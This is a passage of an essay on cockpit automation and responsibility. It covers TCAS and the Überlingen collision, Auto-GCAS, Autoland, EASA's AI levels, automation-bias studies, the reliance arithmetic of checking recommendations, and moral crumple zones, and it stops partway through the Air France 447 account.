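The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. The Tupolev kept descending. The DHL crew followed their TCAS instruction and descended too. The two aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

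German investigators listed the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending and the controller's late reaction among the immediate causes. But they found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described following air traffic control as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

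The Tupolev's crew had therefore received two conflicting instructions, and their manual gave them a reason to follow the controller. He had spoken first, could see both aircraft on radar, and sounded certain. Their choice helped cause the collision, but they had an excuse that a crew would not have today, because in 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

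The regulators had less excuse, because in January 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. The 747 narrowly missed another Japan Airlines aircraft that was descending on a TCAS instruction, and about 100 people were injured.

One can accept ICAO's rule that crews follow TCAS over a controller without believing that TCAS is more reliable. In 2002, a controller's radar screen did not show the instructions TCAS had given each crew, so he could not know that he was sending the Tupolev the same way as the freighter. TCAS can also be wrong, but a crew that follows it can at least expect the other crew to be doing the opposite.

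That expectation can fail. The DHL crew followed their instruction and died because the other crew did not follow theirs. Engineers later changed the TCAS software so that it would more reliably reverse its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and warns the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not respond, Auto-GCAS rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto-GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system,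 credits it with reducing what had been the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots.

The developers wanted Auto-GCAS to stay out of the pilot's way, so they made it wait until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up. This answers the common objection that automatic action takes over decisions that properly belong to the pilot. A fighter pilot may have a good reason to fly low towards a ridge, and the delay leaves the pilot free to do so. The system takes over only when a crash is imminent, and a pilot hardly ever has a reason to crash.

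But because the system acts so late, the pilot has little power to stop it. A conscious pilot can override it but may have only a second or two to judge whether it has made a mistake, and an unconscious pilot cannot override it at all. It would make no sense to say that the student over Arizona approved the recovery by not cancelling it. With Auto-GCAS, pilots are mostly responsible for what they do earlier, such as switching it off without good reason or flying when unfit. The people who designed, tested and approved the system are responsible for the quality of the recovery.

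Auto-GCAS also reverses the usual division of work under supervisory control. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the machine watches and intervenes when needed.

### Two pilots who left Autoland on

Garmin's Autoland does much more than Auto-GCAS and operates for much longer. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button if the pilot of a light aircraft becomes incapacitated, and it can also activate by itself. The system then chooses an airport, flies there, transmits its planned actions by radio, lands and stops the aircraft.

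On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. News outlets reported that this was the system's first use in a real emergency. Controllers had heard an automated voice announce that the pilot was incapacitated, so many people assumed the system had rescued a pilot who could not fly.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave a different account. It said that two pilots and no passengers were on board, and that neither pilot was incapacitated. The cabin lost pressure, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically, as it was designed to do when cabin pressure fell too low. The pilots decided to leave it engaged and monitor it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator described their decision as an exercise of the emergency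 authority that section 91.3 gives a pilot in command.

If this account is right, the pilots were responsible for the landing in a way that the unconscious F-16 pilot was not responsible for his recovery. They could disconnect the system, had several minutes to do so, and had what seem to be good reasons for leaving it on. A lack of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing, so a pilot who feels capable of flying after a loss of pressure has some reason to distrust that feeling. However, the account comes from a company with an interest in defending its crew, and an official investigation could test it against recorded data.

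The operator also described the system as all-or-nothing. The pilots could not turn off its radio announcements, which gave controllers false information about the pilots, and still have it fly the aircraft. It would be fair to hold the pilots responsible for choosing the whole system over flying by hand, but not for each of its functions as if they had chosen them separately.

### A system that compares options

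Recommendations usually concern slower decisions than these, such as whether to divert. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing one example, FOR-DEC AI, to help crews compare options. The company also intends the system to identify what is uncertain and let the crew trace its reasoning. According to AVweb, it was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 entries in an EASA competition at a conference in Cologne in September 2026. A place in the final shows that EASA found the project interesting, but it isn't a safety approval, and AVweb's report cites no test with crews.

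Suppose a passenger has a suspected heart attack, and a system of this kind compares three airports. One is 20 minutes away but has a strong crosswind, another is 30 minutes away in good weather, and the third is 45 minutes away and has the best hospital. The table on the screen reflects a decision as well as information. Every entry is a fact or a forecast, but somebody has decided to include these three airports and leave out a fourth, perhaps a military airfield 15 minutes away. If the system also ranks the airports, somebody has decided how much crosswind to accept in order to land the patient ten minutes sooner.

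Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker. In this example the captain does make the final choice, but she can answer fully for it only if she can find out what the system left out of its comparison and how it weighed the rest. If she can find out but doesn't ask about the military airfield, although she knows the area well, she is partly responsible for the omission. If the system gives her no way to find out, and she has no other reason to think of the airfield, she is responsible only for her choice among the other three airports, because someone else excluded the airfield.

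### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's levels of AI build on the four-stage model and also grade how much authority the user keeps. The fullest definitions are in a March 2024 concept paper, in which EASA divided three levels into six sublevels. The current version, as EASA (2026) summarised it for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, also has a Level 0 for systems that work in the background.

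| Level | What the AI-based system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or a link to a decision | Not graded |
| 1A | Helps the user to acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to make a decision | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
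| 2B | Takes some decisions and acts on them fairly independently; the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; after an alert, the user can override selected decisions | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

The 2024 paper covered Levels 1 and 2 in detail. The new version, which EASA (2026) released in June for ten weeks of consultation, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be at a distance or absent. An unsigned summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ways of overseeing such systems in the new text. A person can monitor the system from a distance and step in when alerted, or an independent technical system can monitor it instead.

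In EASA's scheme, information corresponds roughly to Level 1A, a recommendation to Level 1B, and automatic action to Levels 2 and 3. FOR-DEC AI, as Kairós describes it, would be at 1B. Instructions have no level of their own. The scheme covers only systems that use AI, so it excludes TCAS, but an AI-based system that instructed a crew to climb and left them to fly the climb would presumably also be at 1B. EASA would then treat the crew as having full authority, even though the rules might require them to follow the instruction.

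A pilot with full authority can still have limited control over a decision, even when the system gives a real recommendation. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and it still classifies a system as 1B if the system presents only some of the possible options. The captain who was never shown the military airfield has full authority in this sense, because nobody has to approve her choice among the three airports she was shown.

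The level also doesn't show what the system is doing at a given moment. EASA assigns each system one fixed level according to the most it can do. A 2B system may display information for most of a flight, then offer a recommendation, and make only one decision itself. To work out what the captain should answer for, an investigator has to look at what the system produced at the time.

At Level 2B the user has only partial authority, but the 2024 paper holds that at Level 2 the user "consistently remains accountable for the operations". This conflicts with the ECA and IFALPA's principle that crews' authority should match their accountability. The paper treats accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, and says only that Level 3 will need special consideration.

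EASA could reply that a 2B user can still intervene in every action, and that a captain already answers for a first officer who acts on her own initiative. But the captain can ask the first officer what she is about to do and why. The comparison holds only if an AI-based system can explain itself about as well, and quickly enough for the explanation to be useful. Even if the system can't do this, the captain could reasonably be required to explain what happened, but could not reasonably be blamed for it.

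The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers. It warns against rules that could be read as giving AI-based systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Applied to all machines, this principle would go too far, because TCAS already instructs crews, and the Überlingen collision shows why they should obey. The association's objection to systems whose workings nobody can trace is stronger. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS in advance and can reconstruct why it instructed one crew to climb, but they may not be able to do the same for a neural network.

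### Rules still in preparation

None of EASA's levels is binding law yet. The agency's rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, produced its first proposal on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2, the systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A further proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas such as flight operations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year.

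EASA is cautious about what AI may do. In the 2024 paper, it said that it would at first not accept machine learning in components that need the two highest levels of assurance, which apply where a failure could destroy the aircraft or kill or seriously injure people on board. EASA also told Halldale that the proposed rules would stop safety-related systems from learning while in service. A captain would therefore not find that such a system's behavior had changed between flights unless someone had installed and documented an update.

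Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any 3B system before 2050. If those dates hold, most of the AI-based systems that crews use in the next few years will offer information and recommendations. The forecast could prove wrong, and EASA is already preparing for the higher levels in its June paper.

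EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask of a new system, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations and, for advanced automation, who remains responsible for the decision. These are the right questions, but EASA has not yet answered the second.

### Choices in name only

A system can leave the final decision to a person but give them little to decide. Faas and colleagues studied this in *Don't blame me*, an experiment with 274 people recruited online. Drone experience was not required. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant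 had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select any of the six actions, or only four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the system never removed the correct action. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on a seven-point scale.

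People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt less knowledgeable, decided faster and made better decisions. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups with two, four and six actions in felt responsibility or in accuracy in choosing how to save the drone. Perhaps, when the system reduced the number of options from six to four or two, it removed mainly actions that people would have dismissed anyway, which would leave the difficult part of the choice unchanged.

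The paper is inconsistent about how people judged the AI. Its abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Its results section reports a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < .01), including one between the groups that had one and six actions, but does not clearly state which group's ratings were higher. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. The finding about people's own responsibility has much stronger statistical support (H = 98.87, p < .001) and is not affected by this inconsistency.

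The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence about whether people should have a choice. The simulated system was always right in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, so anyone who pressed the only available button succeeded. A human overseer is most useful when a system is wrong, and the experiment did not measure how often people would catch errors they were able to correct.

Participants given one action were formally able to reject it, and did so in 22 of 700 decisions, about 3 percent. Rejection was rare in all the groups, and Faas and colleagues suggest this was because doing nothing could not resolve the situation. They call such an alternative a "pseudo-choice" and warn that designers may be tempted to add one to make a person seem to be in charge.

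In the last video, every action ended in a crash, so participants with six buttons had no more power to prevent it than those with one. If participants were rating their responsibility for that crash, many of them felt responsible for something nobody could have avoided. But they answered the questionnaire after all ten videos, so they may have been thinking of earlier rounds in which their choice did matter.

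Faas and colleagues go further and argue that if a system left only one suitable and one unsuitable action, it would be unreasonable to hold the person responsible. That seems too strong. A captain who has to choose between a long runway and one that is plainly too short has very little freedom, but she is to blame if she picks the short one. She does need a way to tell the two apart. If the screen shows only two runway numbers and she has no time to look up their lengths, she can only guess, and she deserves neither blame for a wrong guess nor credit for a right one.

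Pilots can have a choice in name only, even when they are able to reject a system's recommendations. A recommendation to divert might arrive too late for the crew to work out an alternative. Or an airline might require captains to justify every rejection in writing, but not every acceptance. Captains would soon learn to treat the recommendations as instructions. If one of those recommendations turned out badly, the airline could say that the captain had been free to reject it, but it would have trouble explaining why it had made rejection so burdensome.

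## When it is right to rely on a recommendation

A captain who has the time and information to reject a recommendation still has to decide whether to accept it. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance.

### Reliance, trust and obedience

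Relying on a system is an action, while trusting it is an attitude. A pilot may follow a system she distrusts because she has no time to work out anything better. She may also habitually check a system she trusts.

Obedience means doing something because someone with authority requires it. It is usually the right response to an instruction from a collision avoidance system. But a captain who obeys a recommendation gives up a decision that is hers to make.

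Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. If the aid is nearly always right, a pilot with this bias will be too, so years of good results can hide it.

Appropriate reliance is an awkward standard for a single decision because it depends on whether the recommendation was right, which the pilot cannot know at the time. By this standard, a pilot who accepts good advice on a coin toss does better than a careful pilot who accepts bad advice. The standard works better over many flights, when someone can count the mistakes. For a single decision, it is fairer to ask whether accepting the advice was sensible given what the pilot could find out in the time available.

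### How much a doubt is worth

An invented example shows why a pilot should not reject every recommendation that looks wrong. A system makes 1,000 recommendations about where to divert, and 20 of them are wrong. The pilot checks each one against the weather, the fuel and what she knows about the airport. Her check flags 80 percent of the wrong recommendations (16) and 5 percent of the right ones (49), so most of the recommendations she flags are right.

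| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Right | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The check is fairly good, yet only 16 of the 65 recommendations it flags, or about one in four, are wrong. Right recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones that even a low rate of false alarms produces most of the flags.

If the pilot overrides every flag, she avoids 16 wrong recommendations and rejects 49 right ones. Let W be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and R the harm from rejecting a right one. Overriding every flag is better than accepting every recommendation only if 16W is greater than 49R, so W must be more than about three times R.

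Whether a pilot should accept a recommendation she doubts depends on how the harm of accepting a wrong recommendation compares with the harm of rejecting a right one. If the recommended runway may be too short and the alternative is ten minutes further away, accepting a wrong recommendation would be far worse, so she should override it. If she doubts only that there are enough hotel rooms for the passengers, and the alternative would delay a sick person's treatment, she should accept it.

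A pilot who makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm. A pilot who accepts every recommendation makes 20 mistakes, and one who overrides every flagged recommendation makes 53. But if accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the first pilot's mistakes add up to 200 units of harm and the second pilot's to only 89.

The pilot can usually do better than either by checking again. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. On average, it flags 12.8 of the 16 wrong recommendations again, but only 2.45 of the 49 right ones. About 84 percent of the recommendations flagged twice are wrong, so overriding them makes sense even if W is only a fifth of R. About 6 percent of the recommendations that pass the second check are wrong.

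A second check is worth much less if it repeats the first one's errors. A weather page on the pilot's tablet may use the same data as the automated system, and if it does, the two will agree even when both are wrong. Asking the controller at the airport would be a better test.

Checking again also takes time. A three-minute delay matters little in a quiet cruise, but with smoke in the cabin it may do more harm than either mistake. The pilot then has to act on the first flag, and the ratio of W to R determines what she should do. Sometimes she can postpone the choice, for instance by turning towards two possible airports that lie in the same direction and checking on the way.

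Real pilots don't know these numbers, and an average error rate can mislead them in unusual conditions. If the system were wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases when many flights are diverting at once, the same check would flag 160 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, so four flags in five would be correct. Pilots should therefore take their doubts more seriously in circumstances the designers may not have planned for.

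### Errors of omission and commission

The example leaves out cases in which the system gives no alert when it should. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, from errors of commission, in which they follow an aid's directive without checking it or despite contrary information. Errors of omission are harder to guard against in one respect, because people have no output to doubt.

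Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested 80 students on a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

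Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65 percent) of its six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it got right and lost about six on the others. But the aid was right 88 times in 100, so the students' supervision added almost nothing, although the gauges and map gave them enough information to correct all its errors.

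Excessive trust does not explain this very well, because the students underestimated the aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong directives. They thought about 82 percent of its directives were correct, when 94 percent were. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. This fits Cummings's warning in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of moral agency. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

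### A false fire warning

Students with little at stake might be careless in ways that professional pilots are not. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) therefore had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which the central warning display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

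When they had time to think, the pilots themselves rejected a possible defense of their decision, that a single warning justifies acting because it is worse to leave a burning engine running than to shut down a healthy one. Checking a few more indicators would also have taken much less time than a typical decision about where to divert.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to remember expected cues that had not been present. This matters for accountability because a captain who tells an investigator that she saw other signs of a fire may be sincere but mistaken. A recording of the displays could correct her account, but it would not show where she had looked.

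Aviation Today mentions a separate study of electronic checklists that sense the aircraft's condition. In one test, 75 percent of crews with these checklists shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper ones. The article presents the difference as evidence of error but does not give the number of crews or the details of the fault.

### Accountability and a second person

Telling the professional pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference, though it might be expected to help if people check less because they feel that the machine has taken over responsibility. However, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

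Students responded more to the instruction. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task with 52 students. Those whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but accountable students showed no such difference.

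Perhaps pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. That would explain the different results, but it would also mean that ordinary professional accountability was not enough to make pilots check a fire warning. Conscientiousness could also explain the link between feeling accountable and checking, since conscientious pilots may do both.

In another experiment, Skitka found that 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in a journal article. Both students in each pair had to monitor the system, but one flew and pressed the buttons while the other also did multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a copilot's other work. Across the experiment, participants made an average of 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, each out of a possible six. Adding the word "verify"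 to each directive did not help, but training about automation bias reduced errors of commission.

The pairs were not much like an airline crew, whose members train together and have fixed procedures for cross-checking. A parallel NASA study used professional pilots and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. According to Skitka, the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced errors. These experiments therefore show that a second person does not always prevent errors, but they don't show that an airliner would be as safe with only one pilot.

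### Advice about where to land

A diversion usually gives pilots more time to think than an engine fire does. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied how 32 professional pilots from four German airlines chose a diversion airport. All but two were first officers. Each flew alone in an Airbus A320 simulation with a tablet that listed nearby airports, their weather and runways, and the fuel remaining on arrival.

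Eight pilots used each of the four versions of the tablet software. The baseline version showed only the information. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third, called continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended an airport. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations. The researchers had tuned the scoring formula by hand instead of using machine learning, but it had so many criteria that a pilot could not easily see why one airport scored higher than another.

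Continuous support fits how pilots already work, because during a normal flight they keep a rough plan for where they would go if something went wrong. Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to encourage forward reasoning, in which a pilot starts with the situation and works towards a decision. They expected a recommendation to encourage backward reasoning, in which the pilot starts with the proposed answer and looks for problems with it.

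In the scenario designed to test overreliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, which is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the software ignored traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what was in the table. They counted a pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as overreliant.

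| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided test for an increase). Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to overrely as those in the baseline, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 39 times, so the effect's size is very uncertain. The results for the other two versions are too uncertain to rank them.

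The pilots' comments help explain the numbers. Two of the eight pilots who received recommendations rejected Hanover because of traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think of options themselves. A display can influence a pilot's choice even without recommending anything. With continuous support, a red highlight for a slightly wet runway discouraged some pilots from choosing Berlin, although they knew the runway was fine.

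Another scenario shows that agreeing with a system is not evidence of overreliance. A passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the software favoured Casablanca. Four pilots the researchers had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. Yet 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support. Many participants would generally have preferred Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

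Pilots given only recommendations were no faster than pilots given continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the baseline. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots who already had a plan could use the recommendation to confirm it, while those without one had to start checking when the recommendation appeared. Preparing before an emergency is one way for pilots to make time to check a recommendation.

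The study's setting limits how well its findings apply to real flights. The pilots worked without a colleague and did not have to fly the diversion. On a real flight, a controller might have told them that Hanover was filling up before they were committed to landing there.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation helps a pilot judge a recommendation only if it would probably have looked different had the recommendation been wrong. The table for Hanover listed the airport's weather, runway and distance, which would have been the same whether the airport was empty or full. Reading them could make a pilot more confident without giving her any evidence about traffic.

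According to Zhang and colleagues, explaining a system's recommendations has had mixed results and can lead even experts to trust the system blindly. They consider confidence ratings more promising, but only if the ratings are well calibrated, meaning that recommendations rated 80 percent likely to be right are right about 80 percent of the time. A system can also give a wrong recommendation a high confidence rating.

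People do not reliably report whether an explanation has changed their behaviour. In a study by the National Intelligence University (2023), participants said they relied more on an AI system's advice when it was more explainable, but their reliance did not increase.

The diversion study suggests that explaining what the software's figures cover is more useful than explaining why it made a recommendation. Only three of the 32 pilots wondered about the reasons for a particular recommendation, but 17 wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Knowing this helps a pilot find what the system has left out, but it is not always enough. The pilots who overlooked traffic at Hanover had already heard that the software considered only what was in the table.

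Pilots could also change the software's criteria and see how its recommendations changed. Some did this when their preferred airport was missing from the recommendations, and took it as confirmation when the airport then appeared. This is weak confirmation, because adjusting the criteria until the airport appears mainly shows that the software can be made to recommend it. One pilot reconsidered his choice when he could not get the software to recommend it.

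### Blame for accepting wrong advice

In the invented example, four of the 20 wrong recommendations pass the pilot's check. If she accepts one of them and someone is hurt, she is not to blame, as long as her check was as thorough as the situation allowed. A pilot who never checks is at fault every time he could reasonably have checked, even though 980 of the recommendations are right. If a wrong recommendation causes harm, his failure to check probably made a difference, because a check would have flagged 16 of the 20.

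A pilot who notices something odd and accepts the recommendation anyway is harder to judge. Since three flags in four are false alarms, accepting it may be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm or when delay is dangerous. It is blameworthy if the possible harm is serious and she could easily have asked one more question.

Some errors are so common that they raise doubts about the standard itself. If virtually every pilot shuts down an engine after a false warning, it is odd to say that each fell below the standard of a competent pilot. But a common practice can still be careless, and the pilots who did this agreed afterwards that they should have had more evidence. Whether they are to blame depends on why they did not check. If they had no time, they have an excuse. If they had time and acted from habit, they are open to some criticism, and so is whoever trained them in the habit.

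The pilots who overlooked traffic at Hanover had less of an excuse. They had plenty of time and knew the software's limits, and five of the eight pilots in the baseline group gave traffic as a reason for avoiding the airport. But a recommendation seems to have made them less likely to think of traffic, which is a reason to blame them less than someone who thought of it and ignored it.

### Rejecting right advice, and moral luck

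A captain can also cause harm by rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Imagine a system recommends the nearest airport for a sick passenger, but another crew has just reported a dangerous crosswind there. The captain has no time to ask again, so she flies to an airport ten minutes further away. The passenger dies, and the wind at the first airport had in fact already dropped.

The captain's rejection of the recommendation was underreliance if judged by the result, but her reasons were sound, and blame should depend on those reasons. If the result decided blame and credit, a captain who rejected the same advice for a reason unrelated to safety would deserve credit when the recommended airport's runway happened to close a minute later.

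Both cases involve what philosophers call resultant luck, which is luck in how an action turns out. It differs from circumstantial luck, which is luck in the situations a person faces, such as whether a captain who reads his phone has faulty descent software.

The usual defence of paying attention to results is that they are evidence of how someone behaved. Suppose half the pilots in the invented example check and override every flag, and the other half accept everything. Out of every 1,000 recommendations, the first group accepts four wrong ones and the second accepts 20. If all we know is that a pilot accepted wrong advice, the odds are five to one that the pilot had not checked.

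By contrast, rejecting a right recommendation in this example is evidence that the pilot was paying attention. Pilots who check reject 49 right recommendations per 1,000, while those who accept everything reject none. The evidence is weaker in practice because real pilots also reject good advice out of stubbornness or overconfidence. Whether the pilot accepted or rejected the advice, an investigator who can establish what the pilot checked has much less need to infer it from the result.

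The pilots' associations feared that captains would try to avoid liability instead of seeking the best outcome, and an airline that judges captains by results adds to the pressure on them to do so. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a paper about managers, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountability often improves decisions but can make them worse when people anticipate what a third party would prefer. An airline can make agreeing with the system a less safe way to avoid blame by asking captains to explain what they checked when they accept a recommendation, as it does when they reject one.

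## Why pilots are blamed when automated systems fail

An airline can decide not to judge its captains by results, but it cannot make newspapers, prosecutors and the public do the same. They usually hear about a flight only after it has gone badly wrong, and they often blame the pilots. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

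### Crumple zones, scapegoats and deserved blame

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission criticised the management and the control room, but it wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

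A moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it, unlike scapegoating, in which people choose someone to blame, often knowing that the person is not at fault. The operators at Three Mile Island had in fact shut off the pumps, so nobody had to lie to blame them. Their actions were easy to describe in a headline, while the layout of the control room and the plant's cost-cutting on maintenance took longer to discover and explain.

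A person deserves blame only if they had enough control and knew, or should have known, enough. But someone can deserve some blame and still receive too much. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. According to *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022), the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and sounded an alert only a fifth of a second before the impact. A year earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She deserved some of the blame because she could have been watching the road, but she did not deserve the share that belonged to the people who had designed her job.

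Showing that someone is in a moral crumple zone therefore requires knowing how much blame they deserve. Elish's term draws attention to a common mistake, but applying it to a particular crew does not show that the crew was blameless.

### Credit for the machine, blame for the pilot

Elish's argument builds on the history of autopilots and cruise control that she wrote with Tim Hwang. They thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a crisis in the law. They wanted the debate about liability to give more weight to what designers and engineers do, and the law to recognise how much more designers know about a system than its buyers do.

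In her later article, Elish explains why blame in aviation tends to shift to pilots. American law makes the pilot in command the final authority, and she writes that courts have consistently treated this as settling who is liable. Publicity for new aircraft has encouraged people to expect more of the machine than of the pilot. A 1986 newspaper article about the Airbus A320 quoted an expert as saying that its computers would protect it from "any dumb moves by the pilot". If people believe this, they will look for a human mistake whenever such an aircraft crashes.

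Certification can also shift blame to pilots, because regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, separately from the person who uses it. On Elish's account, an autopilot that can't continue is still working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. Yet the cause may lie in the handover itself, which no certificate covers. The accident investigator Jerome Lederer similarly argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted narrower categories, including error induced by the aircraft's design.

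Elish relies on a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, so she cannot show how often pilots receive too much blame. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician who typed commands too quickly could trigger a software error, and the machine then delivered a dose but displayed a message that it had not. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a computer mistake.

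Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of trouble apart from patients' reports of pain. A crumple zone is more likely to form when an accident is sudden and public, and when the operators seem to have had a chance to prevent it. Her aviation case, the crash of Air France Flight 447, meets both conditions.

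### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew members. The captain had gone to rest and left two first officers at the controls. In a storm over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The aircraft hit the ocean about four and a half minutes later, after the following events:

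1. The autopilot, which cannot work without a reliable airspeed, disconnected. The flight computers changed to a set of rules called alternate law, under which they no longer prevent a stall.
2. The pilot flying pulled the stick back. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 and lost speed.
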